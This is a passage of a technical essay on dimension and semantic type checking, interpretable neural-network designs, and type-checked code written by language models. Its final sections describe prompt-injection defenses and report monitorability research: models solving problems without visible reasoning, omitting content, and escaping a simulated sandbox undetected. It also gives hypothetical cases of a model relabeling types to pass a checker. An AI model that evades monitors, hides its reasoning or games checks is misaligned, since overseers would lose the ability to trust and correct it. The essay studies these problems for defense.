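A wrong conversion factor between grams and micrograms is a good test of what different checkers can do, because both units measure mass and the factor looks like a pure number.

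| Checker | Multiply by 10⁶ (correct) | Multiply by 10⁻⁶ (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks dimensions only | accepts | accepts |
| Checks units, treats the factor as a pure number | rejects | rejects |
| Checks units, factor declared as micrograms per gram | accepts | accepts |
| Also knows the size of each unit | accepts | rejects |

The second checker rejects both versions, which at least makes the programmer look at the line. Programmers usually satisfy it by declaring a unit for the factor, as they do in F#, which leads to the third row. Allen's example of the last kind is Osprey, an older checker for C. It caught a conversion from miles to meters in which someone had typed 1682 instead of about 1609. In Allen's own language, such a mistake could occur only in the table of conversions.

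An ordinary unit checker can also catch the weather model's error with little extra work. The factor 10⁻⁶ is correct for converting micrograms to grams, but the model used it to convert grams to micrograms. Suppose a shared file declares the factor once, with its correct units, as 10⁻⁶ grams per microgram. Multiplying grams by it then gives grams squared per microgram, which the checker rejects. This is a good reason to keep conversion factors in one shared module, as Danish and colleagues recommend.

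A unit checker can't catch a wrong number entered with a legal unit. In *Experience Report*, Muranushi and Eisenberg (2014) describe a library that makes the Haskell compiler check units, and they used it to write an astrophysics paper in which the compiler checked every quantity. In one demonstration, they calculate the force between two argon atoms 4 angstroms (4 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters) apart, but their final draft gives the distance as 4 × 10⁻⁸ meters. They made the same mistake with the other length in the formula, so the printed force is 100 times too small, even though the program is correctly typed throughout. If they had entered the lengths in angstroms, the library would have done the conversion.

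### How many labels a program needs

Very few programmers use unit checkers. Of the 213 robot systems, only three used a C++ library for units, and none used a language with built-in support. One likely reason is that adding unit labels to existing code takes work. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (2020), which reports on the CamFort project, found about one variable declaration per ten lines of scientific Fortran. A climate model of a million lines would therefore need about 100,000 labels.

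Inference reduces the number of labels a programmer has to write. In a study of small Fortran programs, CamFort could infer about 80% of the labels from the rest. For example, in a five-variable program that computes the height of a thrown object, it needs the programmer to label three variables and infers the other two.

However, leaving labels out can hide errors. The compiler infers whatever label makes the formula consistent, even if the formula is wrong, as with the braking rule that was missing its square. An inferred label therefore can't expose a mistake by conflicting with the other labels.

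### How well people assign units

Ore, Elbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden*, tested how accurately and quickly people choose unit labels for variables. They took 20 pieces of code, each 4 to 57 lines long, from open-source robot software and highlighted one variable in each. Participants picked the variable's unit from a menu of 21 options, which included "no units" and "other". Ore and colleagues randomly gave each question no suggestion, a correct suggestion or an incorrect one, and marked all suggestions as possibly incorrect.

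The 71 participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had passed a short test of the same kind.

| Suggestion | Correct answers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71 of 138 | 51% |
| Correct | 103 of 142 | 73% |
| Incorrect | 39 of 137 | 28% |

Correct answers given without a suggestion took 136 seconds on average. At that speed, 100,000 labels would take about 3,800 hours, or two years of full-time work, and half of them might be wrong. If inference supplied 80% of the labels, the rest would still take about 19 weeks of full-time work.

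Small policies take much less work to label. The braking rule needs three labels, which would take about seven minutes. If its inputs come from standard ROS messages, a list like the one Phriky uses already provides their units. So although annotation time is a strong argument against labeling a climate model by hand, it is a weak one against labeling a program policy with a dozen inputs.

The low accuracy is more worrying, although it may underestimate how well developers would do in practice. Three quarters of the participants had less than a year of experience with robots or embedded systems. More experienced participants did no better, but only three people had more than five years in the field, too few to detect a difference. The menu also spelled out units, so the right choice for a torque was "kilogram-meters-squared-per-second-squared". Only one of the six people who saw a variable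 named "torque" without a suggestion chose correctly. A menu that offered "torque" would probably have made this question easy, which is an argument for semantic types with ordinary names.

Ore and colleagues also note that people who wrote the code would probably do better than people unfamiliar with it. An overseer who reviews a policy written by a search algorithm didn't write the code either, and so lacks that advantage.

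Participants relied mostly on variable names, then on the arithmetic around the variable. A synthesized program may have no meaningful names, and a reviewer who works out a label from faulty arithmetic may choose the one label that hides the fault.

### Labels from tools and language models

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy about as much as correct ones raised it. In the group given incorrect suggestions, about 22% of answers repeated the suggestion, which is close to the whole drop in accuracy. If a tool is right with probability p, the results in the table imply that people using it would be accurate 28 + 45p percent of the time. This exceeds the 51% that people achieve alone only if p is above about 0.51, so Ore and colleagues recommend that tools make a suggestion only when they are more than 50% confident. Phriky made seven suggestions for the 20 variables in the experiment, five of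 them correct.

The same formula predicts that if a tool were right 90% of the time, people who used its suggestions would be right about 69% of the time, so they would do better to accept every suggestion. The formula may not hold for such a tool, because about half of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong, which gave participants good reason to distrust them. People would probably learn to trust a more reliable tool, but they might miss more of its mistakes.

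Language models could suggest labels, since they can read the names and comments that people relied on. Cheng and colleagues' AI Buckingham already uses one to assign dimensions, but from written descriptions of problems rather than source code. To judge a model that labels source code, an overseer would need to know both its average accuracy and how often it is wrong on code that contains a unit error, where a wrong label does the most harm.

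Any automatic inference can produce labels that are consistent but wrong. In *Precise inference of expressive units of measurement types*, Xiang, Luo and Dietl (2020) present a system that can annotate a whole Java program with units, and they consider it essential that people can inspect the result. Labels taken from outside the program, such as from a distance sensor's documentation, are less prone to this problem because they can conflict with a faulty formula.

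## Type structure inside neural networks

Unlike v, a and d in the braking rule, the numbers inside a neural network don't measure known quantities. Some researchers still try to give them types, either by building the network so that each internal value has a fixed role or by training it so that people can work out the roles afterward.

### Why hidden values have no dimensions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer changes. Nobody assigned units to these numbers, and training doesn't fix their scale. Suppose a rectifier produces a value h and the next layer multiplies it by a weight w. Making h ten times larger and w ten times smaller leaves the output unchanged. A checker could therefore give h any dimension, such as length or time, as long as it gave w a dimension that compensates. Every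 weight would then act like one of Bridgman's free constants, and no such network would fail the check.

A single hidden value often doesn't match a single concept either. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model whose neurons are mostly easy to label, then trained an ordinary layer to imitate one of its layers. Each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed about 150 of the original layer's neurons, so any one label would leave out most of what it carries.

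Language models also normalize their lists of numbers, often by dividing each number by the root mean square of the whole list. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13), so the original scale is lost. Normalization also adds up the squares of all the numbers, which is valid only if they share a dimension, and the division then cancels that dimension. Even a list of lengths would be dimensionless after the first normalization, and a dimension checker would have no dimensions left to compare.

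A useful type inside a language model therefore has to be a semantic type, and the design has to tie the value to what it represents, as the speedometer does for v. The value needs one declared meaning, such as "the preceding token". The network must restrict which parts can write the value and which can read it, because otherwise a layer could store something else there. There must also be a test that could show the declared meaning to be false, using data that played no part in choosing it.

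### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, built such restrictions into a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. In an ordinary transformer, all components add their results to the same list of numbers. In a Transformer Program:

- Each component writes to its own slot, which no other component can change.
- An attention head, which moves information between tokens, reads one variable that determines what to look for, one variable to search and one variable to copy. A learned rule pairs each value of the first with one value of the second, and the head copies from the nearest match.
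- A feed-forward layer, which works on one token at a time, is a lookup table with two inputs.
- Some heads count matches instead of copying.

The simplest program has two heads. It reads sequences such as a1b2b2a and has to give the number that followed the last letter's earlier appearance, here 1. At every position, the first head copies the preceding token into a new variable. The second head finds a position where that variable is "a" and copies the token at that position. The program got every test sequence right.

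After training, software converts the network to Python and works out types by following what gets copied, much as Kennedy's compiler follows units. The first head can only copy tokens, so labeling its output a token is correct whatever the network learns. Lookup tables, however, output only numbered categories, and a person has to read the table to find out what each one means. In a program that checks brackets, category 13 means "an opening bracket followed by the wrong closing bracket". Some categories have no clear meaning. In a program that finds names in news text, one category contains "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match".

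The restrictions usually reduce accuracy. The network must choose one variable to read, but training works by small adjustments, so the network starts with mixtures of all the options and gradually sharpens each mixture into one choice. On seven small tasks, such as sorting short sequences, five programs got over 99% of tokens right. Standard transformers did better on most of these tasks, and with longer sequences and more symbols the gap grew to over 50% in the hardest setting. On the news task, the program did better than a small standard transformer, with an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false names, of 76.1 against 70.5.

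The accuracy figures also overstate how well the programs perform, because they count correct tokens, and an answer with one wrong token is still wrong. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 240 models for each task and measured both per-token and whole-answer accuracy. The table shows some of their best models.

| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
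| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse a sequence | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Add two numbers, with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| List values from most to least frequent | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add two numbers | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Changes to the models and their training data later raised the last figure to 76.3%, but a search for counterexamples still found wrong sums.

One of their programs labels each value in a list with the number of times it occurs. It made no mistakes on the test lists, but a constraint solver found that it answers "six" for a list of seven 4s. The readable code shows that the program counts seven correctly but cannot output "seven" because no training example needed that answer. A declared output type of "whole number from 1 to 7" would have exposed the missing answer without any test.

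A second network of the same design could answer "six" but still failed on 42 lists, all with a value that occurs six or seven times, so the missing answer was not the only problem. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained from scratch, a bigger change than a repair. All five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 lists of up to seven values drawn from six symbols.

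Correct labels don't guarantee a correct answer. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the frequency program should return 4, 3, 1 but returns 4, 4, 1. One of its variables correctly holds the number of 4s. The last step multiplies that count by a learned weight for each possible answer and adds the result to that answer's score. Without the count, 3 leads 4 for second place by 15.894 to 15.797. Adding the count's contribution lowers the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so the program picks 4. This last step still combines counts and tokens in one sum with unrestricted weights, as the CartPole program does with positions and velocities.

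Larger programs are also harder to read. Friedman and colleagues analyzed a sorting program of about 300 lines, while the frequency programs each have over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors in these programs but not the whole method of ranking. Their solver took about 100 minutes to check another program on inputs of length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours. Converting a network into a program can also fail. At one point in training, an addition network that was still using mixtures got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16%.

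### Concepts that a person can correct

A concept bottleneck model has a middle layer whose values represent concepts that people can name. The first part of the network predicts these concepts from the input, such as black wings in a photo of a bird, and the second part uses them to predict the species. Someone who sees that the model has missed the black wings can set that value to 1, and the second part then recalculates the species. The training photos come with concept labels, so anyone can also test whether the model's values are right.

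However, these values are usually fractions between 0 and 1, so a single value can encode more than one fact. Suppose a braking network has a value for "obstacle near", and training pushes it to 0.99 on dry roads and 0.91 on wet ones. Both mean "near", so the concept looks accurate, but the second part can learn to brake earlier at 0.91. Researchers call this leakage. If a person corrects the value to 1, the network loses the information that the road is wet.

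*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy beyond what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts, and warns that correcting a leaky model may make it less accurate. Restricting each concept to yes or no removes most of the leakage, but *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such models start with far lower accuracy and improve slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts. Giving each concept several numbers tends to increase leakage, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

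Preventing leakage reduces accuracy most when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two models that identified bird species with only 22 concepts. The model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time. The other model, which had 500 unnamed values in addition to the concepts, was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the concepts about equally well. Its training penalized any mistakes that remained when every concept had its true value, which taught it to respond properly to corrections. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted values, almost as many as two separately trained models without leakage.

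Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable. For an overseer, it is clearly less interpretable because its prediction depends on 500 unnamed values in addition to the named ones, whereas anyone who knows the stricter model's 22 values can reproduce its prediction. Still, the leaky model is 26 points more accurate, which is a strong reason to accept the unnamed values. The experiment also shows that a named value can remain correctable even when information can reach the prediction through other values.

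A related experiment suggests that training can attach a meaning to a value without rewarding the network for predicting it. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons in an ordinary network and overwrote them with the true concepts during part of each training step. When the neurons were no longer overwritten, they separated photos with and without their concept with a score of about 81%, where 50% is chance. That is too low for a label someone has to rely on.

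Concept bottlenecks now exist in larger language models. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from June 2026, describes Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of over 33,000 concepts. It comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The score for each output token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. But the sum would be exact whatever the concepts meant, so its exactness doesn't show that a value named "medicine" carries only information about medicine.

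### Networks with few connections

Weight-sparse transformers limit what each part of the network can read and write, without anyone naming the parts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the network as possible while maintaining performance on the task. The parts that remained, called a circuit, were about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

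One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One value detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. These values behave like typed variables, although people named them afterward.

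A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues describe one of its values as the nesting depth, but the network computes it by averaging an open-bracket signal over all tokens so far. Two open brackets give 0.2 after 10 tokens and 0.02 after 100. They predicted from this that the model would fail on long lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A dimension check would miss the problem because a count and an average are both pure numbers, but a semantic type that separated "brackets" from "brackets per token" would expose it.

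Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models, and they report that more complex circuits still represent a concept with several values that also serve other purposes.

The circuits also may not reflect how the full model works. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually give smaller circuits, then used the pruning method to look for a circuit that performs an absurd task: continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found one with about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time, while a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. In another circuit, a value that responded to female names after pruning had responded to male names in the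 full model. This is partly because pruning weakens signals and the final normalization scales them up again, so a faint trace of the right answer can look like a complete mechanism. Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself.

A stricter test keeps the whole network and asks whether one label for one weight is true. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, proceeded as follows:

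1. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed.
2. A language model wrote a short Python function meant to pick out those places, such as "numbers beginning with 20".
3. They restored the weight only where the function applied, which had to undo at least 75% of the damage. Restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%, and the function could apply to at most half the text.
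4. They repeated the test on ten pieces of new text.

In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a label that passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no such label. The labels also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Limiting how many neurons are active at once, instead of limiting their connections, makes neurons easier to label accurately, at least in a small model. In Korznikov and colleagues' network, each layer has 8,192 neurons, and only eight can be active at a time. A language model described 100 neurons and then used each description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model of equal quality and 50% for guessing. The ordinary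 model needed only an eighth as many neurons per layer. The network had just five layers and was trained on children's stories, so it is unknown how many extra neurons a large model would need.

### Dimension types during training

If a model's parameters are physical quantities to begin with, dimension types can apply to training itself. Houston Haynes develops this idea in two papers from March 2026. A gradient is the rate at which the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, changes with a parameter. Haynes (2026), in *Decidable By Construction*, points out that its dimension is simply a quotient, so a compiler that can check a formula can also check the formula's derivatives. Haynes (2026), in *Adaptive Domain Models*, applies the rule to updates:

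dimension of gradient = dimension of loss / dimension of parameter.

Training subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from each parameter, so the learning rate must have the dimension of the parameter squared divided by the dimension of the loss.

The braking problem shows what this would reject. Suppose a model predicts stopping distance as vr + v²/(2a) and must learn the reaction time r and the deceleration a. The loss is the squared error in distance, so its exponents are [2, 0, 0].

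| Parameter | Its exponents | Its gradient | Learning rate it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | [1, -2, 0] | [1, 2, 0] | [0, -4, 0] |
| r | [0, 1, 0] | [2, -1, 0] | [-2, 2, 0] |

The two parameters need learning rates of different dimensions, but basic gradient descent uses one number for both. At 20 m/s, with r at 1 s and a at 5 m/s², the model predicts 60 m. If the vehicle takes 70 m, the gradient is 160 for a and −400 for r. A learning rate of 0.005 then lowers a by 0.8 m/s² and raises r by 2 s. If the code stores r in milliseconds, the same learning rate raises r by only 0.002 ms. A compiler that followed the rule would reject the shared learning rate before any update changed the model, whereas an ordinary array-shape check would accept it.

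Haynes's remedy is to divide each parameter by a reference value with the same units, for example a by 5 m/s² and r by 1 s, and to train the resulting pure numbers. A single learning rate then passes the dimension check, but, as with Bridgman's constants, the check no longer restricts anything. Haynes also notes that changing the reference values changes what a step means. The benefit is that the reference values are declared, so a reviewer can question them.

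Kennedy's algebra, which underlies these checks, is well established, but connecting it to training is a proposal. Haynes also wants the compiler to reject updates that leave a declared range or break a geometric constraint, and to keep the evidence for these checks when a new model replaces an old one. *Adaptive Domain Models* specifies experiments on prediction quality, errors and cost but doesn't report results. Its numbers come from small worked examples, such as a pressure calibration with two parameters. The models it describes would work alongside a language model, supplying predictions and checking calculations, so the proposal doesn't give units to the language model's hidden values.

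### Labels after training

A label stays accurate through training when the design lets the labeled variable hold only what the label describes, as with the copied tokens in a Transformer Program. But the name given to a learned quantity can become inaccurate during training, even when every update is dimensionally correct.

Suppose the braking model leaves out the 1 s reaction time and learns only the deceleration a, from runs at 20 m/s. The vehicle needs 60 m to stop, so fitting that distance gives an a of 3.33 m/s² instead of 5 m/s². The learned value has the name and units of a deceleration, but it isn't the vehicle's deceleration, because the effect of the delay has leaked into it. If a mechanic measures the brakes and corrects a to 5 m/s², the predicted stopping distance drops to 40 m and becomes less accurate. Correcting a leaky concept in a neural network can make its predictions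 worse in the same way.

An engineer can detect this drift by measuring deceleration on a test track. Most hidden values in a language model have no comparable measurement, so their labels are only as reliable as the tests on new text that support them, such as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's. Someone has to repeat those tests whenever further training changes the weights.

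## Type-checked programs written by language models

A language model's hidden activations are hard to label, but many models now act by writing code, which can include types. The program is then the policy, and a type checker can examine it without access to the network that produced it.

### Propose, check and retry

The usual arrangement is a loop:

1. The model receives a task, a list of functions it may call and the type its program must have.
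2. It writes a program, and a type checker examines the program before any of it runs.
3. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. If the check succeeds, the program runs.

Suppose a model writes the braking rule and forgets to square the speed. It gets an error message showing a time on the left and a length on the right. The model can restore the square, but it can also declare d a time or multiply the left side by an invented constant of 20 m/s. All three versions pass the check, but only the first is correct. Whoever sets up the loop therefore has to set the labels of v, a and d in advance and stop the model from changing them or inventing constants with dimensions.

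Recent models need few retries to produce well-typed programs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system that requires a model to write its programs in the typed language Haskell. ELBA averaged 0.13 retries per run, and the model failed to produce a well-typed program in only 7 of 2,688 runs.

### Checking a program as the model writes it

A model writes code one token at a time, so a checker can also run before the program is finished. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, do this for TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. Each time the model proposes a token, their software checks whether the program so far, with that token added, could still be completed as a well-typed program. If not, the software discards the token and the model picks another. An ordinary type checker can't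 do this because it checks only complete programs.

In one example, the model CodeLlama has written `parseInt(num`. The variable `num` is a number, but `parseInt` needs text. Without the type-checking software, CodeLlama continues with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The software rules that out and searches for a way to convert a number to text. It finds that every number has a function `toString` that returns text, so it allows `.toString()`. CodeLlama then continues with that.

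Mündler and colleagues tested six models. These are results for three of them on 159 programming problems, with four attempts at each:

| Model | Programs that don't compile: free, constrained | Correct programs: free, constrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 103, 44 | 29.1%, 30.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86, 28 | 41.0%, 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17, 2 | 79.6%, 81.8% |

With the constraint, 59 more of Gemma's 636 programs compiled, but only about 7 more were correct. For Qwen2.5, 15 more compiled and about 14 more were correct. Presumably Qwen2.5, the stronger model, made type errors in programs that were otherwise right, while most of Gemma's programs would have been wrong anyway. Across all six models and two problem sets, the constraint cut compile errors by more than half but raised the number of correct solutions by only 3.5% for new programs and 5% for translations from Python. The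 gain was 37% when the task was to repair programs that didn't compile.

Even these gains depend on which programs the constraint was applied to. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without it and used the constraint only to regenerate the others, because their software covers only part of TypeScript. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to every program. Unconstrained generation then gave significantly more correct programs in 22 of 24 combinations of model, problem set and randomness setting. Qwen2.5, for example, got 82.3% right without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

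Biagiola and colleagues blame the parts of TypeScript that the checker doesn't support. For example, the checker rejects a call to a function defined later in the program, although TypeScript allows it. A model about to write such a call has to write something it would otherwise rarely produce, and may then ramble until it runs out of time or tokens. In a separate test with grammar rules instead of types, a checker that accepted every valid program did improve results, by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one.

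A dimension checker also rejects some harmless programs, so it could do the same kind of damage. Checking token by token also prevents the model from revising what it has already written. Once it has written `v / (2*a) >`, the right side has to be a time. The model might write `d / v`, which happens to give the correct rule in another form, or it might write the reaction time `r`, which would make the vehicle ignore the obstacle. A model that finishes the program and then reads an error message can still go back and add the missing square to `v`.

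### Unit faults in generated code

Several studies mention unit errors in code written by language models, but there is little data on how often they occur. *Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications* (2025) describes a test in which models had to draw shapes in millimeters with a chip-layout library that works in micrometers. All of them had difficulty to some degree. Some skipped the conversion, which turns a 10 mm arrow into a 10 micrometer one. Others used the wrong unit for the library. Llama models tended to treat it as millimeters, Claude models sometimes as nanometers, and GPT-4o occasionally as meters. In some cases the model treated the user's request for millimeters as a mistake.

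Those models are old, so the test is weak evidence about current ones. A dimension check would miss these errors, as it would have missed the Mars Climate Orbiter error. A unit checker can't help either while the library accepts numbers without units.

Generated simulation code has similar faults. *Text2Model* (2025), which has language models write simulations of chemical reactors, counts wrong unit conversions separately from unit conflicts within equations. A unit checker catches the conflicts but can miss the wrong conversions. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (March 2026) still lists unit translation as a weak point when a molecular simulation depends on several linked assumptions.

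No published experiment seems to have returned a dimension checker's messages to a language model and counted how many more of its programs were correct. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses a simulation framework in which each building block adds a known term to an equation, so the checker can read the whole equation from the input file, without running the simulation, and compare it with the intended one.

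Feedback from the checker worked better than having the model check its own work when the intended equation was stated correctly. When the model wrote that statement from its own reading of the request, a misreading could spread into the code, and the feedback worked worse than self-checking.

Dimension labels would probably behave the same way. If a model labels a sensor reading in seconds as meters, every error message will push the code toward matching the wrong label. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 wrong submissions of engineering code and finds that the agents' own checks covered too little, used generic criteria or rested on the same mistaken assumptions as the code. This is a good reason to take labels from the sensor's documentation rather than from the model.

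### Labels for origin and permitted use

For an agent that reads email and edits files, physical dimensions are of little use, and the useful semantic types record where a value came from and what the program may do with it. The main threat is prompt injection, in which a web page or message contains instructions and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, a system introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025 that divides the work between two models. One sees the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The other extracts values from untrusted text but can't give instructions to the first. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a policy function inspects the labels and allows or denies the call. For example, if a plan would send a confidential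 report to an address from a stranger's message, the policy can deny the call because the stranger isn't a permitted reader.

These labels take effect while the plan runs. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Python's loose typing makes it difficult to check a plan beforehand. ELBA can reject some plans earlier, because Haskell's types also record what a program may do to the outside world. A plan for an agent that compiles bibliographies could look like this:

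```
plan :: BibIO ()
plan = do
  hits  <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
  entry <- dblpFetchBib (head hits)
  appendToBibFile entry
```

The type `BibIO` allows three actions: searching DBLP (a database of computer science papers), fetching an entry from it, and adding an entry to the bibliography. A fetched entry has the type `Trusted Bib`, and `appendToBibFile` accepts no other type. Only the library can create a trusted entry, so the model can't give that type to an entry it has made up.

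Suppose the model tries to get around this by adding a line that writes its own text to the file:

```
  writeFile "refs.bib" "@article{smith2026, ...}"
```

The checker rejects the whole plan before any step runs. `writeFile` has the type `IO`, which allows any use of files or the network, and a `BibIO` plan can't contain it.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with an ordinary agent on 100 bibliographies. The ordinary agent got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA made no such errors in 925. But the type doesn't guarantee that a paper is relevant, and the plan above passes the check even though it crashes if the search finds nothing.

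The same approach would work for physical quantities. If the sensor's library is the only code that can create values of type distance, a model can't relabel a time as a distance to pass the type check.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Scala's types to stop an agent's code from leaking secrets. The code receives text from a protected file in a wrapper called `Classified`, and may apply a function to the text only if that function cannot write, print or send anything. The code can count the characters, for example, but the count stays in the wrapper, and trying to copy the text to an ordinary file causes a type error.

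With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Eleven of the trials were direct or deceptive requests for secrets. Without the wrapper, MiniMax M2.5 gave secrets away in eight of those and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two.

### The cost in completed tasks

Writing typed code does little by itself to hurt an agent's performance. When Odersky and colleagues replaced ordinary tool calls with typed Scala programs, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better on customer service tasks. One of them also tried to fix real software issues, and its success rate on those fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

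Policies on the flow of information cost much more. Zhou and colleagues measured this on 21 tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, without any attacks:

| Model | ELBA: no policy, policy | CaMeL: no policy, policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 18, 10 | 15, 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16, 9 | 16, 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16, 10 | 17, 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14, 8 | 13, 4 |

Across the four models, ELBA's completion rate falls from 76 to 44% and CaMeL's from 73 to 24%. ELBA's loss comes from labels that it checks while the program runs, not from the type checker, which the models satisfied almost every time. When a program reads untrusted data, its permissions drop to those of the data's source, so a program that has read an unknown website can no longer write to the user. This stops injected instructions, but it can also stop the program from giving the user a harmless summary of the page.

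The CaMeL figures call for some caution because ELBA's developers produced them. In their runs with attacks, CaMeL completed 21 to 29% of the Slack tasks. Odersky and colleagues quote results from CaMeL's own developers of 49% and 69% with two other models. Differences in models or policies might explain the gap, but the loss in completed tasks varies so much that it is hard to predict for a new application.

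The policies added no protection against the benchmark's standard attacks, which all failed against every model even without policies. Zhou and colleagues then simulated a worse case by forcing part of the agent to follow the injected text. Without policies, between 16 and 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none did, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. That is a large loss for routine office work, but it may be acceptable where a single leak would do serious harm or where a person can review the blocked steps.

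### Reasoning outside the program

Types restrict the program that runs, but not the model's reasoning in choosing it. A dimension check accepts the braking rule if the model writes 20 in place of the 2, and a reader can't tell from the code whether the 20 was a slip, a misunderstanding or a deliberate choice. A bibliography agent could likewise leave out every paper that contradicts its user, and every entry in the file would still be trusted. Odersky and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover wrong results. They add that a program could leak a secret, bit by bit, through the time it takes to run.

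Some decisions never appear in the code. An ELBA plan may call a language model partway through, for example to decide whether to refine a search or write to the file. The new call has to obey the same type, but someone reading the plan sees only the prompt, not the reasons for the decision.

An overseer could look for those reasons in the text that models write while working on a problem, but this is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in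 *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

Choosing a factor for a braking rule takes far less thought than that. Written reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the model didn't choose the 20 on purpose. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only under explicit instructions, so how often models do it in normal use is unknown.

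Monitoring only a model's actions also has limits. In another test, the institute told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

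Unlike such a monitor, a type checker doesn't have to judge whether an action looks suspicious. It rejects `writeFile` in a `BibIO` plan whatever the model's reasoning, so hidden reasoning doesn't weaken the guarantee. But someone must have expressed the forbidden behavior as a type, and dimensions alone can't rule out the 20. The earlier test with an obstacle 30 m ahead would expose the 20, but it could miss a rule that goes wrong only in other situations. An overseer who can't rely on the model's reasoning therefore has to verify the program over the whole range of v²/(ad).
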